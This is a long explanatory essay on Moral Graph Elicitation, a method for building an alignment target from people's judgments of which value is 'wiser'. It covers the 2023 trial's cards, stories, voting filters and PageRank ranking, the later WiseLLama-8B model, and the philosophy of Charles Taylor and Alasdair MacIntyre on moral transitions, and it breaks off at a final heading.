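# Judging which of two values is wiser in a given context

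## What it means to call one value wiser than another

Moral Graph Elicitation is a method for deciding which values an artificial intelligence (AI) model should follow when it responds to people. A participant reads a short first-person story about someone who used to base a certain kind of choice on one value and now bases it on another. The participant then judges whether this person became wiser. If most participants agree that the person did, the method adds an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows together make up a "moral graph".

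The method comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation. Edelman and Klingefjord (2023), in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, proposed an early version under a grant from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A few months later the institute tried it on 500 people who matched the United States population in age, sex and political affiliation. They considered, for instance, how ChatGPT should answer a parent whose ten-year-old will not do his homework, or a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The definitions come from a paper of the following year, by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

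Klingefjord and his co-authors chose the everyday word "wiser" because they think it gives most people the right intuitions about how to compare values. They also give it a specific meaning, which is easier to understand after learning what problem they wanted the word to solve.

### Why not average, or vote?

To train a language model towards some standard, developers need the standard in a form that a training procedure can use. Klingefjord and colleagues call this form an alignment target, which is a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function (a rule for scoring the model's behaviour) and then approximately optimise. One familiar alignment target is a large set of comparisons in which paid labellers choose the better of two outputs. Another is a "constitution", a short list of written principles that a language model applies when it compares outputs itself.

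A target meant to represent human values has to draw on many people, who will not all name the same values. Klingefjord and colleagues reject, for two reasons, three ways of aggregating these values: holding a vote and taking the most popular, converting each value into a list of numbers and finding the average, and looking for "bridging" values, which win support from the most diverse groups.

Averaging people's values has two problems. The first is that values depend on context. A person with a family of twelve in a small town and a single person in a city may disagree about what matters mostly because they face different situations, and an average of their answers loses the information about which value is useful where. The second is that people's values change as they meet new situations and notice things they had overlooked. Taking an average or a majority means choosing what the paper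 calls "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge," because it gives equal weight to someone who has learned something and someone who has not yet learned it.

Suppose ten parents say how a model should advise on a child who won't work. Eight choose discipline. The other two choose another approach, because they relied on discipline for years and then came to think they had been missing something. Discipline wins the vote, and the organisers never find out that the two dissenters have tried both approaches.

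The objection about context does not rule out voting by itself, since organisers could hold a separate ballot for each context. The objection about learning is stronger, but it assumes that people's values change "productively", as Klingefjord and colleagues put it. Edelman's outline *Human Moral Learning* describes this kind of change: people have a working set of values, they find in a hard situation that the set is inadequate, and after a period of learning they arrive at a replacement which they recognise as an upgrade. Edelman calls this an idealised model, and people also change their values because they are tired or frightened, or because their friends changed theirs. If the two dissenting parents had merely given up on a quarrelsome child, the ballot would have lost nothing by ignoring their history.

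Anyone who wants to use changes in people's values as evidence needs a way to tell learning from drift. Asking whether a person became *wiser* is meant to provide one. The method still requires a majority vote for each arrow between values, but people now vote on whether someone became wiser.

### Values, cards and contexts

In ordinary speech, a "value" may be a single word such as "freedom", a slogan, a goal or a political position. None of these helps much in steering a model. In an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot, and the statements that passed included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can both approve of the second statement while disagreeing about what the right thing is.

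Klingefjord and colleagues start instead from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choosing and care about for more than their usefulness. In their example, someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it should allow the kind of intimacy that the person treasures in friendship. Both are criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because only it reflects something the person wants to honour or cherish.

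*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* then makes the idea more concrete by asking what a person pays attention to while choosing. Its final definition of a value is a set of things that people often attend to together in some shared kind of choice, and which they regard as part of living well. Honesty, on this account, is several values. In a short talk with the same title, Klingefjord describes one person who is honest by noticing whether a statement feels right in the body, another who watches for words that a listener might take too strongly, and a third who checks that the evidence supports the claim. All three would say they value honesty, but they attend to different things and will sometimes act differently.

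A values card is a written summary of one value, with a title, a sentence and a list of what someone who holds the value pays attention to. Klingefjord says in the talk that the list is the important part and the title and sentence matter little. Two cards from the 2023 trial, both about the homework problem, are useful to compare.

| | Inspiring Discipline | Igniting Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | ChatGPT should inspire and instil discipline | ChatGPT should spark real curiosity in the user, and help the user spark it in others |
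| What to attend to | Examples of discipline that can inspire the user | Moments when the user's eyes light up with interest |
| | Role models who embody discipline | Signs of real curiosity in the user |
| | Strategies for instilling discipline | Openings to guide the user towards their passions |
| | The sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions | |

The lists are more informative than the titles, though they do not fit the definition perfectly. "Strategies for instilling discipline" looks like an instrumental criterion, which the definition is supposed to exclude. The card also describes what an attentive adult would notice in a room with a child, such as the child's eyes lighting up, which ChatGPT cannot see in a text conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they ask people which values they themselves would use in responding, and that the best values for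 a model may differ.

The remaining term is context, a short phrase that names a morally relevant feature of a situation. The context for this pair is "When motivation is an issue"; others are "when advising someone in distress" and "when the user has a decision to make". A context is narrower than a situation. The homework problem might also involve a frightened child or a quarrel between the parents, and each of these features could call for a different value. The same context can also arise in other situations, such as when an adult keeps abandoning a language course. A claim that one value is wiser than another holds only for a stated context, so a finding about motivation doesn't show how a model should advise a parent whose child runs into the road.

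### The definition

A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. Edelman and Klingefjord had given a similar definition in their 2023 proposal, where an arrow between two values meant that it is enough to consider the wiser one.

In a rough example using the two cards, a father who wants his son to do his homework looks for routines and role models. Over time he learns to look for whatever already interests the boy and to build on it. If he finds that this gives him what he wanted when he insisted on discipline, then curiosity is wiser for him when motivation is the issue, though he may still want discipline at bedtime.

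The definition also needs a reason why the old value has become unnecessary, because a person can stop needing a value by ceasing to care. A nurse worn down by years of short staffing may no longer feel the need to let tenderness guide their choices, but we wouldn't call that wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues give two acceptable reasons as examples, so others may also count.

The new value may clarify the old one by bringing out what was really important about it. The paper's example is the move from discipline to curiosity. In its account, both values point towards the same underlying good, a sense of achievement, and someone who makes this move is likely to feel that it clarified what had mattered all along. The paper adds that curiosity gets at this good "more effectively", which is a slightly different claim. Which approach produces more achievement in children is a psychological question,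 and a participant could answer it without any view about what is worth caring for. The idea of clarification comes from Taylor, who called such a change of view an "epistemic gain".

The new value may instead balance the old one with something else that matters. A man who prides himself on frankness tells a friend exactly what is wrong with her novel, and she stops writing. Later he learns to ask himself which true things she can use at this stage. He now has a way of choosing that includes both honesty and tact and lets him judge when one should come before the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this kind of value "more comprehensive".

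A change of values that does neither of these is a shift in focus. In the 2023 trial, the parenting question also produced a value about fostering a healthy family environment. A parent might well move from igniting curiosity to this value, but would then be deciding that some other good was important. Participants did not find either value better, so no arrow should connect them.

This definition does not match the question that participants answer. The definition concerns a person who has learned to choose by the new value and can report that the old one has become unnecessary. Participants mostly have not made that move themselves. They judge a fictional character who has, and they use "wiser" as they understand the word. The institute's report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), calls their answer a "proxy" for agreement that the second value is more comprehensive. The 2024 paper acknowledges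 that the wording of the stories makes the intended reading more likely but does not guarantee it.

### What "wiser" is supposed to exclude

The proxy is only as good as participants' ability to keep "wiser" apart from several things that resemble it.

*Preferred* is the term closest to *wiser*, but *OpenAI x DFT* states that participants do not say which value they like more. A mother may prefer discipline because she likes a quiet, orderly house, and still agree that a parent who learned to work with a child's curiosity had learned something. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper that describes the method, contrasts these judgments with voting, which treats values as competing preferences.

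A value can be more general without being more comprehensive. "Helping children to flourish" covers discipline, curiosity and much else, but a parent who adopted it would know less about what to look for when the homework is not getting done. The institute says it wants arrows to lead towards more comprehensive values, not more general ones, and notes that the cards all have roughly the same level of detail.

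The wiser value also should not have to be the more common one. Edelman and Klingefjord give the example of a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, who may have better ideas than most people about how to advise a patient in difficulty. Few participants would come up with the doctor's value unprompted, but many might recognise it as wiser than their own when they read it. In 2023, Edelman and Klingefjord said they hoped the data would show this.

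Finally, "wiser" does not mean *morally correct*. Klingefjord and colleagues present it as an advantage that their definition needs no final justification, such as a universal rule or a principle of maximising pleasure. The definition only compares two values, and the wiser of the two may still be bad. For example, a feudal lord might stop attending to whether his tenants fear him and start attending to whether they are fed and housed, because he realises he really wanted a stable estate. By the definition he has become wiser, even if he has not questioned whether he should be a lord at all.

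If the judgments work as intended, they identify steps in moral learning that people can recognise without agreeing on a complete moral theory. But participants' answers may instead reflect which values a majority already finds attractive. The method also assumes that a series of changes amounts to moral progress if each change looks like a gain to the people judging it, which the lord's tenants might have doubted.

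## How a judgment is collected and becomes an edge

Participants in the 2023 trial first chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT: the questions about homework and abortion, and one about which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If someone offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about choices they had made, or about a person they admired, until it could fill in a values card. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants ended up with a card. The median participant finished everything, including the judgments about wisdom, in 15 minutes.

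The method requires several people to vote on the same pair of values, but people who care about the same thing rarely describe it in the same words. So before showing anyone a new card, the system searched its existing cards for similar ones, comparing the lists of what to attend to and ignoring the titles. GPT-4 then decided whether someone following one list would notice exactly the same things as someone following the other. If so, the participant saw the older card and said how well it fitted. In a later check, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. Merging left 85 values, about one for every six participants.

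### Choosing a pair and writing its story

Eighty-five cards make 3,570 possible pairs, too many for 500 people to judge. So GPT-4 groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another, and writes stories only about values in the same group. One group included "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity".

This grouping has a large effect on the result, because participants vote only on pairs that GPT-4 has proposed. The value from the doctor with the exceptional bedside manner might improve on three others, but it can get only one arrow if GPT-4 proposes only one of those pairs. The system also wrote its stories in the background while participants were still adding cards, so values added late had less time to gather votes.

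Given a pair of values, GPT-4 answers a chain of prompts in the voice of a person who has moved from one value to the other. It first states what both values were really about. For the move from discipline to curiosity, it answered that the speaker had wanted discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth. It then states what has become clearer about the old value. In this example, it answered that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.

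GPT-4 then explains how each item on the discipline card changes. Examples and role models are still useful, but the speaker now finds them among curious people too, who often achieve great things in their field. Guiding someone towards their passions replaces strategies for instilling discipline. The sense of achievement remains, and the speaker finds it more fulfilling when it comes from following an interest than from sticking to a routine.

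Finally, GPT-4 turns these answers into a short story, which participants read alongside the two cards. The narrator used to think discipline was the key to success, kept to routines, and often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research that the narrator didn't have to force. The narrator concludes that curiosity can be a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow and achieve.

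The prompts fit clarification better than balancing, because the steps in the paper have GPT-4 identify only what became clearer. That works for discipline and curiosity. But for a move from frankness to a value that includes both honesty and tact, GPT-4 would still have to name one thing that both values were about, even though the point of the move is that a second thing also matters.

The first prompt also presupposes that the two values have something in common, and a fluent writer can nearly always find something. Discipline and a healthy family environment both concern a child's wellbeing at some level, so a story could describe a parent's move from one to the other as discovering what they had wanted all along. Participants therefore have to notice when a story presents a shift in focus as a wisdom upgrade, which is harder when the story is persuasive.

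The astronomy story is also odd because it has no child in it. The original question was about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at his computer, while the story's narrator discovers a hobby. The context "When motivation is an issue" links the two because it covers both. A participant could sincerely agree that the astronomer became wiser and still doubt that the boy needs more encouragement to follow his interests, since he may already be doing that at the computer.

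### Three stories and the possible answers

Each participant judges three stories. The system represents values as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and picks the stories closest to the participant's own value. The discipline story would probably go to a parent who had talked about routines, not to someone who had talked about the Capitol riot.

As a result, people tend to vote on pairs that resemble their own concerns. This may well be an advantage, because they are more likely to have thought about the matter. But it means the voters on any single arrow are not a representative sample of Americans, even though the 500 participants as a whole were.

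Participants judge whether the person in the story became wiser. The two accounts of the trial differ on the possible answers and how they were used. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, participants could answer yes, no or not sure, and an edge appears if a majority agree that the new value is wiser. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, participants could answer that the change was an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or that they were unsure. The institute then discarded an edge if a substantial minority thought it pointed the wrong way, or if the answers were too spread out (high entropy).

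The fourth answer matters because it lets participants report a shift in focus. With only three answers, a participant who thinks the narrator has started caring about something else must say "no" or "not sure", and that "no" looks the same as one from a participant who thinks the narrator has become more foolish. The 2024 paper's account may only be a simplification, since both accounts describe the same 500 people.

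Neither account gives numbers for the filters. *OpenAI x DFT* refers readers to the project's public code for the details, and it mentions three tests for an edge but describes only two. An invented example shows how much the missing numbers matter.

Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the answers, where p is the share of voters who choose each answer. It is 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer and 2 bits if voters split evenly over four answers. Suppose 15 people judge the discipline-to-curiosity story and another 15 judge a story about moving from discipline to a healthy family environment.

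| Answer | Discipline to curiosity | Discipline to family environment |
|---|---|---|
| Became wiser | 11 | 8 |
| Became less wise | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated or parallel | 2 | 5 |
| Not sure | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy | 1.24 bits | 1.40 bits |

For curiosity, the four answers contribute 0.33, 0.26, 0.39 and 0.26 bits, for a total of 1.24. Under the simple majority rule both moves become edges, since eight of fifteen is a majority. The direction test favours the family environment if anything, because nobody thinks this narrator became less wise. Only the entropy test can separate the two. A limit of 1.3 bits would keep curiosity and reject the family environment, a limit of 1.5 would keep both, and a limit of 1.2 would reject both.

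The entropy of such a small vote is also unstable. If two of the five people who answered "parallel" had answered "wiser" instead, the entropy for the family environment would fall to 1.24 bits, the same as for curiosity. And entropy measures only how spread out the answers are, not which answer is most popular. If eleven people had answered "parallel" and the other four had split as before, the entropy would still be 1.24 bits, but there should be no edge. So the institute must also require that most voters choose "wiser".

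### What the trial produced

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 edges. If all 500 participants judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgments, or about 15 per edge. The true average must be lower, because some judgments went to pairs that did not become edges. The judgments were probably also spread unevenly across edges, because the system chose stories by similarity.

Fifteen votes is a small number for a majority rule. If each voter were equally likely to answer "wiser" or something else, "wiser" would still win a majority half the time, but it would get eleven or more votes only about 6% of the time. So an edge with eleven votes out of fifteen is reasonable evidence that people like those voters lean towards "wiser", while an edge with eight is hardly any evidence.

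Participants rarely disagreed about which value was wiser. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, 71 potential edges had enough votes to consider, and the institute dropped 2 of them because of such disagreement. The paper gives a slightly different measure, with unresolved conflicts leading to omissions "about 4% of the time".

These figures are hard to reconcile. Removing 2 edges from 71 leaves 69, but the paper reports 100. Perhaps the institute later accepted edges with fewer votes, or counted an edge separately for each context, but neither account explains the difference. The figure of 2 out of 71 covers only disputes about direction, and few people are likely to answer "less wise" after reading a story that GPT-4 wrote to make the change look like a gain. It does not show how many pairs failed because participants thought the two values were parallel or because too many were unsure. Those failures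 would be better evidence of whether people can tell a wisdom upgrade from a shift in focus.

The graph also contained one small cycle, in which following the arrows from a value leads back to it. This should not happen within a single context if "wiser" is used as defined. Edelman and Klingefjord had predicted in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* that cycles would appear where groups were defending their own interests instead of asking what was wise. They proposed removing the edges involved, erasing the related votes and handling the dispute by another method, such as negotiation. In the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the cycle's edges.

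The paper presents the near absence of cycles as a sign that the graph is coherent. This is some evidence, since random arrows would produce more cycles. But the graph is very sparse, with 100 edges among 85 values, and a cycle can form only where the pairs people judged make a loop. A participant who sees three stories is unlikely to see all three pairs from any set of three values.

### How PageRank picks a winner

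Several values may have arrows pointing to them in the same context, so the method needs a way to choose among them. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, which the founders of Google devised to rank web pages. A page scores highly if other pages link to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a high-scoring page. In a moral graph, the arrows from less wise values to wiser ones take the place of links.

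Suppose that, in the motivation context, three cards have arrows to "Igniting Curiosity", which has an arrow to an invented card about helping a child find his own reasons to work. Two other cards have arrows to a card about keeping the home calm. If we only counted the arrows pointing to each card, the card about a calm home would rank above the one about the child's own reasons, two to one.

With the conventional settings, PageRank gives every card a base score of 0.15 and passes 85% of each card's total along its arrows. Cards that no arrow reaches stay at 0.15. Curiosity receives 85% of three such scores, which brings it to about 0.53. It passes 85% of that to the card about the child's own reasons, which reaches about 0.60, while the calm home gets only 0.41. The card about the child's own reasons ranks higher with only one arrow because that arrow comes from a value that several others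 point to.

Edelman and Klingefjord defended this kind of reasoning with an example in their 2023 proposal. If Alice thinks Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then perhaps Alice's vote should also count towards Carla's value, since Alice has said that Betty is wise about this. They suggested an adjustable setting for how far to follow such a chain, because a model that followed it a long way might act on values that few people had voted for directly. The scheme assumes that judgments of "wiser" carry over from one step to the next.

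One value in the trial illustrates the difference PageRank makes. Klingefjord and colleagues looked at "Informed Autonomy", the value most often given by participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The method is supposed to raise values that come from experience in this way, though this is one value in one scenario.

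### The narrator's change and the participant's

The definition of "wiser" concerns a person who has changed and no longer needs the old value, but participants in the trial judged a fictional person invented by GPT-4. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* describes an original design that was closer to the definition, in which participants finished by deciding whether another value was more comprehensive than the one they had just articulated. They would have compared their own value with a possible replacement, though without having lived by the replacement. In the trial, a participant's own card might appear in one of the stories, because the system favoured similar values, but the person who changed was always the fictional narrator.

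This changes what a "yes" means. The astronomer reports no longer needing discipline, which is what the definition requires. A participant can accept the report, agree that the astronomer is wiser, and think, "I would never finish anything that way." By the definition, this participant does not consider curiosity wiser than discipline, but the method records a vote that it is. The participant agreed to a claim about one person, but the arrow represents a claim about the context in general.

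Klingefjord and colleagues hold that people can evaluate moral reasoning without having lived through it, and they cite participants' strong agreement on the direction of the transitions. This seems partly right. People learn from biographies and novels, and a bystander may judge a transition more fairly than the person who made it, who has a reason to believe the trouble was worth it. But agreement among bystanders does not show what they would say after trying the new value themselves. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the answers of people who had made the transition with those of people who had only read about it, and neither account of the trial separates the two groups.

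The interviews sometimes turned up changes that participants had really made. In one transcript, a woman begins by saying that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asks about a hard decision of her own, she recalls a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She says she would have had an abortion then because she was more concerned about herself, but that she has since matured in her faith and is no longer pro-choice. She is describing how she became wiser, or at least believes she did. The chatbot made a single card from her account, "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The change did not become an arrow, because arrows came only from votes on stories.

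Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that later versions could replace the generated transition stories with ones from participants' own chats. The stories would then be true, or at least sincere, and GPT-4 would have less influence on them, but voters would still be judging someone else's change. The trial came closest to asking about participants' own values in a survey question at the end, when they saw where their value was between two neighbours in the graph and 89% called its position fair.

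### What became of the method after 2024

The paper describes two ways to train a model on a moral graph. In one, the developers find the moral context of a user's question, look up the highest-ranking value for that context, and have people or a language model rate how well each possible answer follows that value's card. In the other, they generate one answer for every value that applies and train a scoring model to prefer the answers that are based on values higher up the graph.

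Klingefjord and colleagues did neither in the paper, but they showed how the lookup might work. They prompted GPT-4 to generate contexts during a conversation about a child who didn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin, match these to contexts in the graph, and write its replies using the cards it found. They said they were already fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further) on a new, larger moral graph, and would soon know whether users preferred the model. The institute had earlier described a graph with 100 cases instead of three and participants from around the world, and estimated that it needed $50,000 for participants and computing.

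In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The team planned to generate synthetic data based on the same theories of moral learning, fine-tune a model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the result. He warned that a moral graph might need to be bigger than the team expected before it improved on existing approaches.

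In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small open model LLaMa-3.1-8B-Instruct. To train it, the institute collected and generated questions that were harmful, heavy or exploratory, and used a chain of prompts to work out what someone answering each question should attend to. A language model then wrote answers based on these considerations. The trained model labels parts of its replies with the situation and the consideration behind them. In the published example, a passage recommending extreme sports has a label about "forbidden thrills" and the feeling of being fully alive.

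WiseLLama-8B kept the idea that a value consists of things to attend to in a particular kind of situation. But its model card, the page that documents the model, doesn't mention stories, votes or arrows between values. The considerations came from a language model, whereas the 2023 trial took them from interviews with 500 people. The institute released the training data, but according to the card, no paper accompanies the model. WiseLLama-8B did not learn from people's judgments about who became wiser, so it can't show whether such judgments make a model better.

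No larger moral graph seems to have appeared since. *Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025, illustrates the method with the original trial and repeats its results. It describes the training step as a possibility, in which the winning values "could then be used" to generate or select ChatGPT's answers to the girl considering an abortion.

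## Wiser as a gain in understanding: Charles Taylor on transitions

Klingefjord and colleagues took the idea of clarification from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who was working on the more general problem of how two people can settle a moral disagreement by reasoning if they share no standard for settling it. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor (1989) answers that they can sometimes show that the move from one view to the other is a gain in understanding. If he is right, then someone who says that the narrator of a story became wiser may have a reason for saying so, beyond liking the narrator's new value.

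### Proof, and arguing from what someone already accepts

Taylor begins with why people think this can't be done. In the dispute over abortion, for example, one side finds it obvious that a foetus is not a person, the other finds it obvious that it is a human life, and neither can persuade the other. He says most students in a beginners' philosophy class will conclude that moral views are subjective. He thinks they give up too early because they expect a moral argument to work like a proof.

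He calls this the apodeictic model, from a word meaning "demonstrable". On this model, you refute someone by presenting facts or principles that he has to accept whatever else he believes, and that disprove his position. Taylor agrees that nobody can refute a person this way if he rejects a basic moral principle with a clear head and no reservations.

The ad hominem model requires less. The phrase usually names the fallacy of attacking the speaker, but Taylor uses it for an argument that starts from what a particular person already accepts. The arguer assumes that this person is confused, or is avoiding something he could not honestly deny, and tries to show this. Taylor's example is an argument with a Nazi. The Nazis did not openly defend murder, but claimed that their victims were not really of the same species, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. People who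 make such excuses still recognise some ban on killing, so a critic can attack the excuses without having to argue for the ban. Taylor doesn't expect this to convert many Nazis, but he thinks it shows that they are wrong.

What someone already accepts has to be more than what he happens to want. The fact that a smoker can't stop wanting cigarettes is no argument for smoking. Taylor says that if he stopped wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch, the goal would simply lapse. But if a person stopped caring about cruelty, we would think something was wrong with him. Taylor calls commitments of this kind strong evaluations, and only they can be starting points for a moral argument. The moral graph similarly requires that people care about a value for more than its usefulness. But the narrator of the astronomy story concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow, and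 enjoyment by itself is not a strong evaluation.

Reformers have a different complaint about the ad hominem model, which Taylor finds in John Stuart Mill. They object that arguments starting from people's existing commitments will never take anyone far from them. Taylor replies that people are committed to more than they have noticed. In his view, as Calhoun describes it in *Morality, Identity, and Historical Explanation*, there is often a gap between what people officially believe and what they need to believe to make sense of their own moral reactions. An argument can move people by pointing out that gap. To show how, Taylor turns to the history of science, where people have also changed their minds about what counts as a good explanation.

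### The argument in steps

Taylor's argument about transitions has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some moral disputes have no shared criteria. That is, nothing that both sides must acknowledge is also enough to show which side is right.
2. Even so, someone can sometimes show that moving from view X to view Y reduces error.
3. Nobody can tell an equally plausible story in which moving from Y to X reduces error.
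4. So Y is better than X, although there is no final standard and Y may itself turn out to be mistaken.

Taylor describes three kinds of argument that can support the claim about reducing error. They differ in how much common ground they need.

Sometimes the new view explains the old one's failures. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they needed to identify what pushes a cannonball after it leaves the cannon. Philosophers in Padua looked for it and never found it. Galileo and his successors held that continued motion needs no explanation. Their theory made better predictions, and it also explained why the Aristotelians had struggled with this problem for so long. Both sides could argue from the problem because the Aristotelians already knew they had it.

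The new view may instead succeed in a way that the old one cannot explain. Many thinkers before Galileo believed that understanding nature meant finding our place in a meaningful order. Better machines would not have impressed them, and a sceptic can say that we prefer modern science only because we like machines. Taylor answers that the older thinkers recognised a mechanic's practical understanding as a lower kind and assumed that it could never amount to much. Their view cannot explain how that kind of understanding went on to transform the world.

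Taylor thinks that some moral changes have the same structure. In 1757 a crowd in Paris could watch the public torture of a man who had tried to kill the French king, a scene that opens Michel Foucault's book on the history of punishment. The spectators thought pain mattered, but they also thought that a horrible crime had upset the order of the world and that only a horrible punishment could restore it. Once people stop believing in that cosmic order, much less competes with their old concern about pain. Taylor admits that the change had other causes too, some of them possibly sinister.

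The most unusual kind of argument rests directly on the removal of an error. Taylor imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He rubs his eyes and looks again carefully, and the elephant is still there. Although an elephant is very unlikely, he trusts the second look because he knows that rubbing his eyes and looking again improves his sight. In another example, Joe does not know whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has vaguely assumed that love and resentment can't go together. When he realises that they can, he knows that he loves her. Pete, in a third example, screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings. He stops when he sees that he had felt entitled to more because he was the eldest, a principle he would never have accepted if anyone had stated it.

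In these cases, people judge the change to be a gain without first showing that the new view is true. Joe trusts what he thinks now because he knows how he changed his mind. A friend could bring about the same change in conversation by offering him this description of his feelings. Taylor believes that this is the most common kind of practical reasoning in everyday life. It is also the closest to the stories in Moral Graph Elicitation.

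Taylor's term for the result of such a transition, "epistemic gain", is narrower than the everyday word "wiser", because a person can make an epistemic gain and live a worse life. He uses the term for the step by which people come to see their own society as one of many possible ones. They may be unhappier afterwards, he says, and may lose something valuable that only an unquestioned way of life can give, but they understand the human condition better.

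### MacIntyre's stricter test

Taylor took the idea of judging transitions from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* starts with ordinary people whose understanding of their own lives collapses. A man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly, then is suddenly fired. Someone falls out of love and cannot understand how he was so mistaken about the other person. Evidence that had looked clear now fits several interpretations.

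Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, explains how MacIntyre thinks people get out of such a crisis. Because the person has also lost confidence in his own judgment, he needs both a better belief and a new story that explains how he could reasonably have held his old beliefs and how they misled him so badly. In a later book, MacIntyre required a person or a whole tradition in crisis to solve the problem that caused the crisis, explain why the earlier view was open to that kind of failure, and fit both into the longer history.

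Taylor and MacIntyre agree that the result is provisional. Taylor quotes MacIntyre's remark that we can claim only to have the best account anyone has given so far, and that our idea of what makes an account the best will also change. But MacIntyre asks for more than Taylor's direct removal of an error. Joe can say what he was confused about, which is enough for Taylor, while MacIntyre would also want to know why Joe had assumed that love excludes resentment. This extra requirement seems useful, because people who have merely swapped one enthusiasm for another often can't explain what was sensible about the old one.

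The astronomer's story probably doesn't meet that standard. The new hobby solves the problem of exhaustion, but the story doesn't explain why discipline had seemed right or whether it had achieved anything. MacIntyre contrasts Shakespeare's Hamlet, who learns from his crisis that he could be wrong again, with Jane Austen's Emma, who goes straight from recognising an error to embracing a new truth. The astronomer is more like Emma. A story of a few sentences probably has little room for Hamlet's kind of lesson, but participants who admire a neat ending may be rewarding the feature that MacIntyre distrusted.

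### Do the premises hold?

Probably fewer disputes lack shared criteria than philosophers tend to suggest. *how can traditions be commensurable* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, makes this point against MacIntyre. People from very different traditions can agree that governments should not arbitrarily kill or imprison their citizens, even if they disagree about why. Likewise, two Americans who disagree about discipline and curiosity both want the ten-year-old to do well. Taylor's argument still applies to them, but they don't need it, because they could start by finding out what happens to children raised in each way.

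Taylor also relies on shared criteria more than the premise suggests. He admits that something like a criterion remains when a new view explains an old one's failures, or succeeds where the old one could not. Only directly removing an error is supposed to require no criterion. Even then, Joe and his friend must share the standard that being confused is a fault, though few people, if any, would reject it.

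The claim that a person can show that the move reduces error is easiest to accept for the elephant. People have rubbed their eyes and looked again thousands of times, and they can check what they see by touching the animal. Joe has had much less practice at finding out whom he loves. Suppose that a year later he decides he had talked himself into loving Anne because he was afraid of being alone. That change would also feel like clearing up a confusion, but the two changes can't both be gains. So unless Joe has some other way to check, feeling clearer is weak evidence that he is right.

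In a related objection, Renahan (2013), in *From Authenticity to Accountability*, argues that Taylor credits people who interpret themselves with a kind of clairvoyance, as though they moved towards an ever clearer vision of the good. He finds this picture of moral life too concerned with the self, and wants people to answer to others for their self-understanding. Taylor's own example partly supports Renahan. We believe that Pete has grown up partly because things at home are much better, and his younger siblings are better witnesses to that than Pete is.

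Pete's case also depends on his rejecting the principle once he hears it. In a family where the eldest son inherits the farm and everyone thinks this proper, a boy could say openly that he is owed more, so there would be no hidden belief to expose. His parents might still think him unjust, but they would need a different argument. So even this kind of reasoning, which seems to require so little, works only on someone who rejects the old belief once he sees it clearly.

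The asymmetry between X and Y is the hardest premise to apply to everyday values. It holds for Galileo because nobody can tell a plausible story of a physicist who improves her understanding of cannonballs by going back to Aristotle. Discipline and curiosity are a harder case. Imagine a woman who follows her interests from pottery to Portuguese to the piano and drops each when it gets difficult. Then a teacher makes her practise scales for half an hour a day. After a year she can play the music that attracted her to the piano, and she realises she had mistaken the excitement of starting something for love of it. She has moved from curiosity to discipline, and by Taylor's test she has removed a confusion.

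Her story and the astronomer's seem about equally plausible. One could keep the asymmetry by narrowing the context, so that curiosity is wiser for people worn out by routine and discipline is wiser for those who never finish anything. That seems right as advice, but the 2023 graph used the context "When motivation is an issue", which covers both kinds of people. Or perhaps both women needed the same larger value, which includes knowing when to persist and when to follow an interest. In that case neither original value is wiser than the other.

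This difficulty doesn't show up when each participant judges a single story. A participant who reads about the astronomer may well answer "wiser", and another who reads about the pianist may give the same answer. To check for it, researchers could have the language model write the reverse of every story with the same care and show it to a separate group. If both directions won a majority, this would show that people can learn something by moving either way, and there should be no edge between the two values.

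Taylor intends an argument about a transition to support only a modest conclusion, that a person who holds X would do better to hold Y. The argument has no consequences for someone who holds a third view, and a later view may replace Y in turn. By contrast, a proof that gravity weakens with the square of the distance refutes every other formula, including ones that nobody has proposed. Taylor's kind of argument fits an arrow between two cards quite well, but it fits a ranking of all the cards in a context less well, since a ranking also compares cards that no argument has connected.

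### Levy's objections

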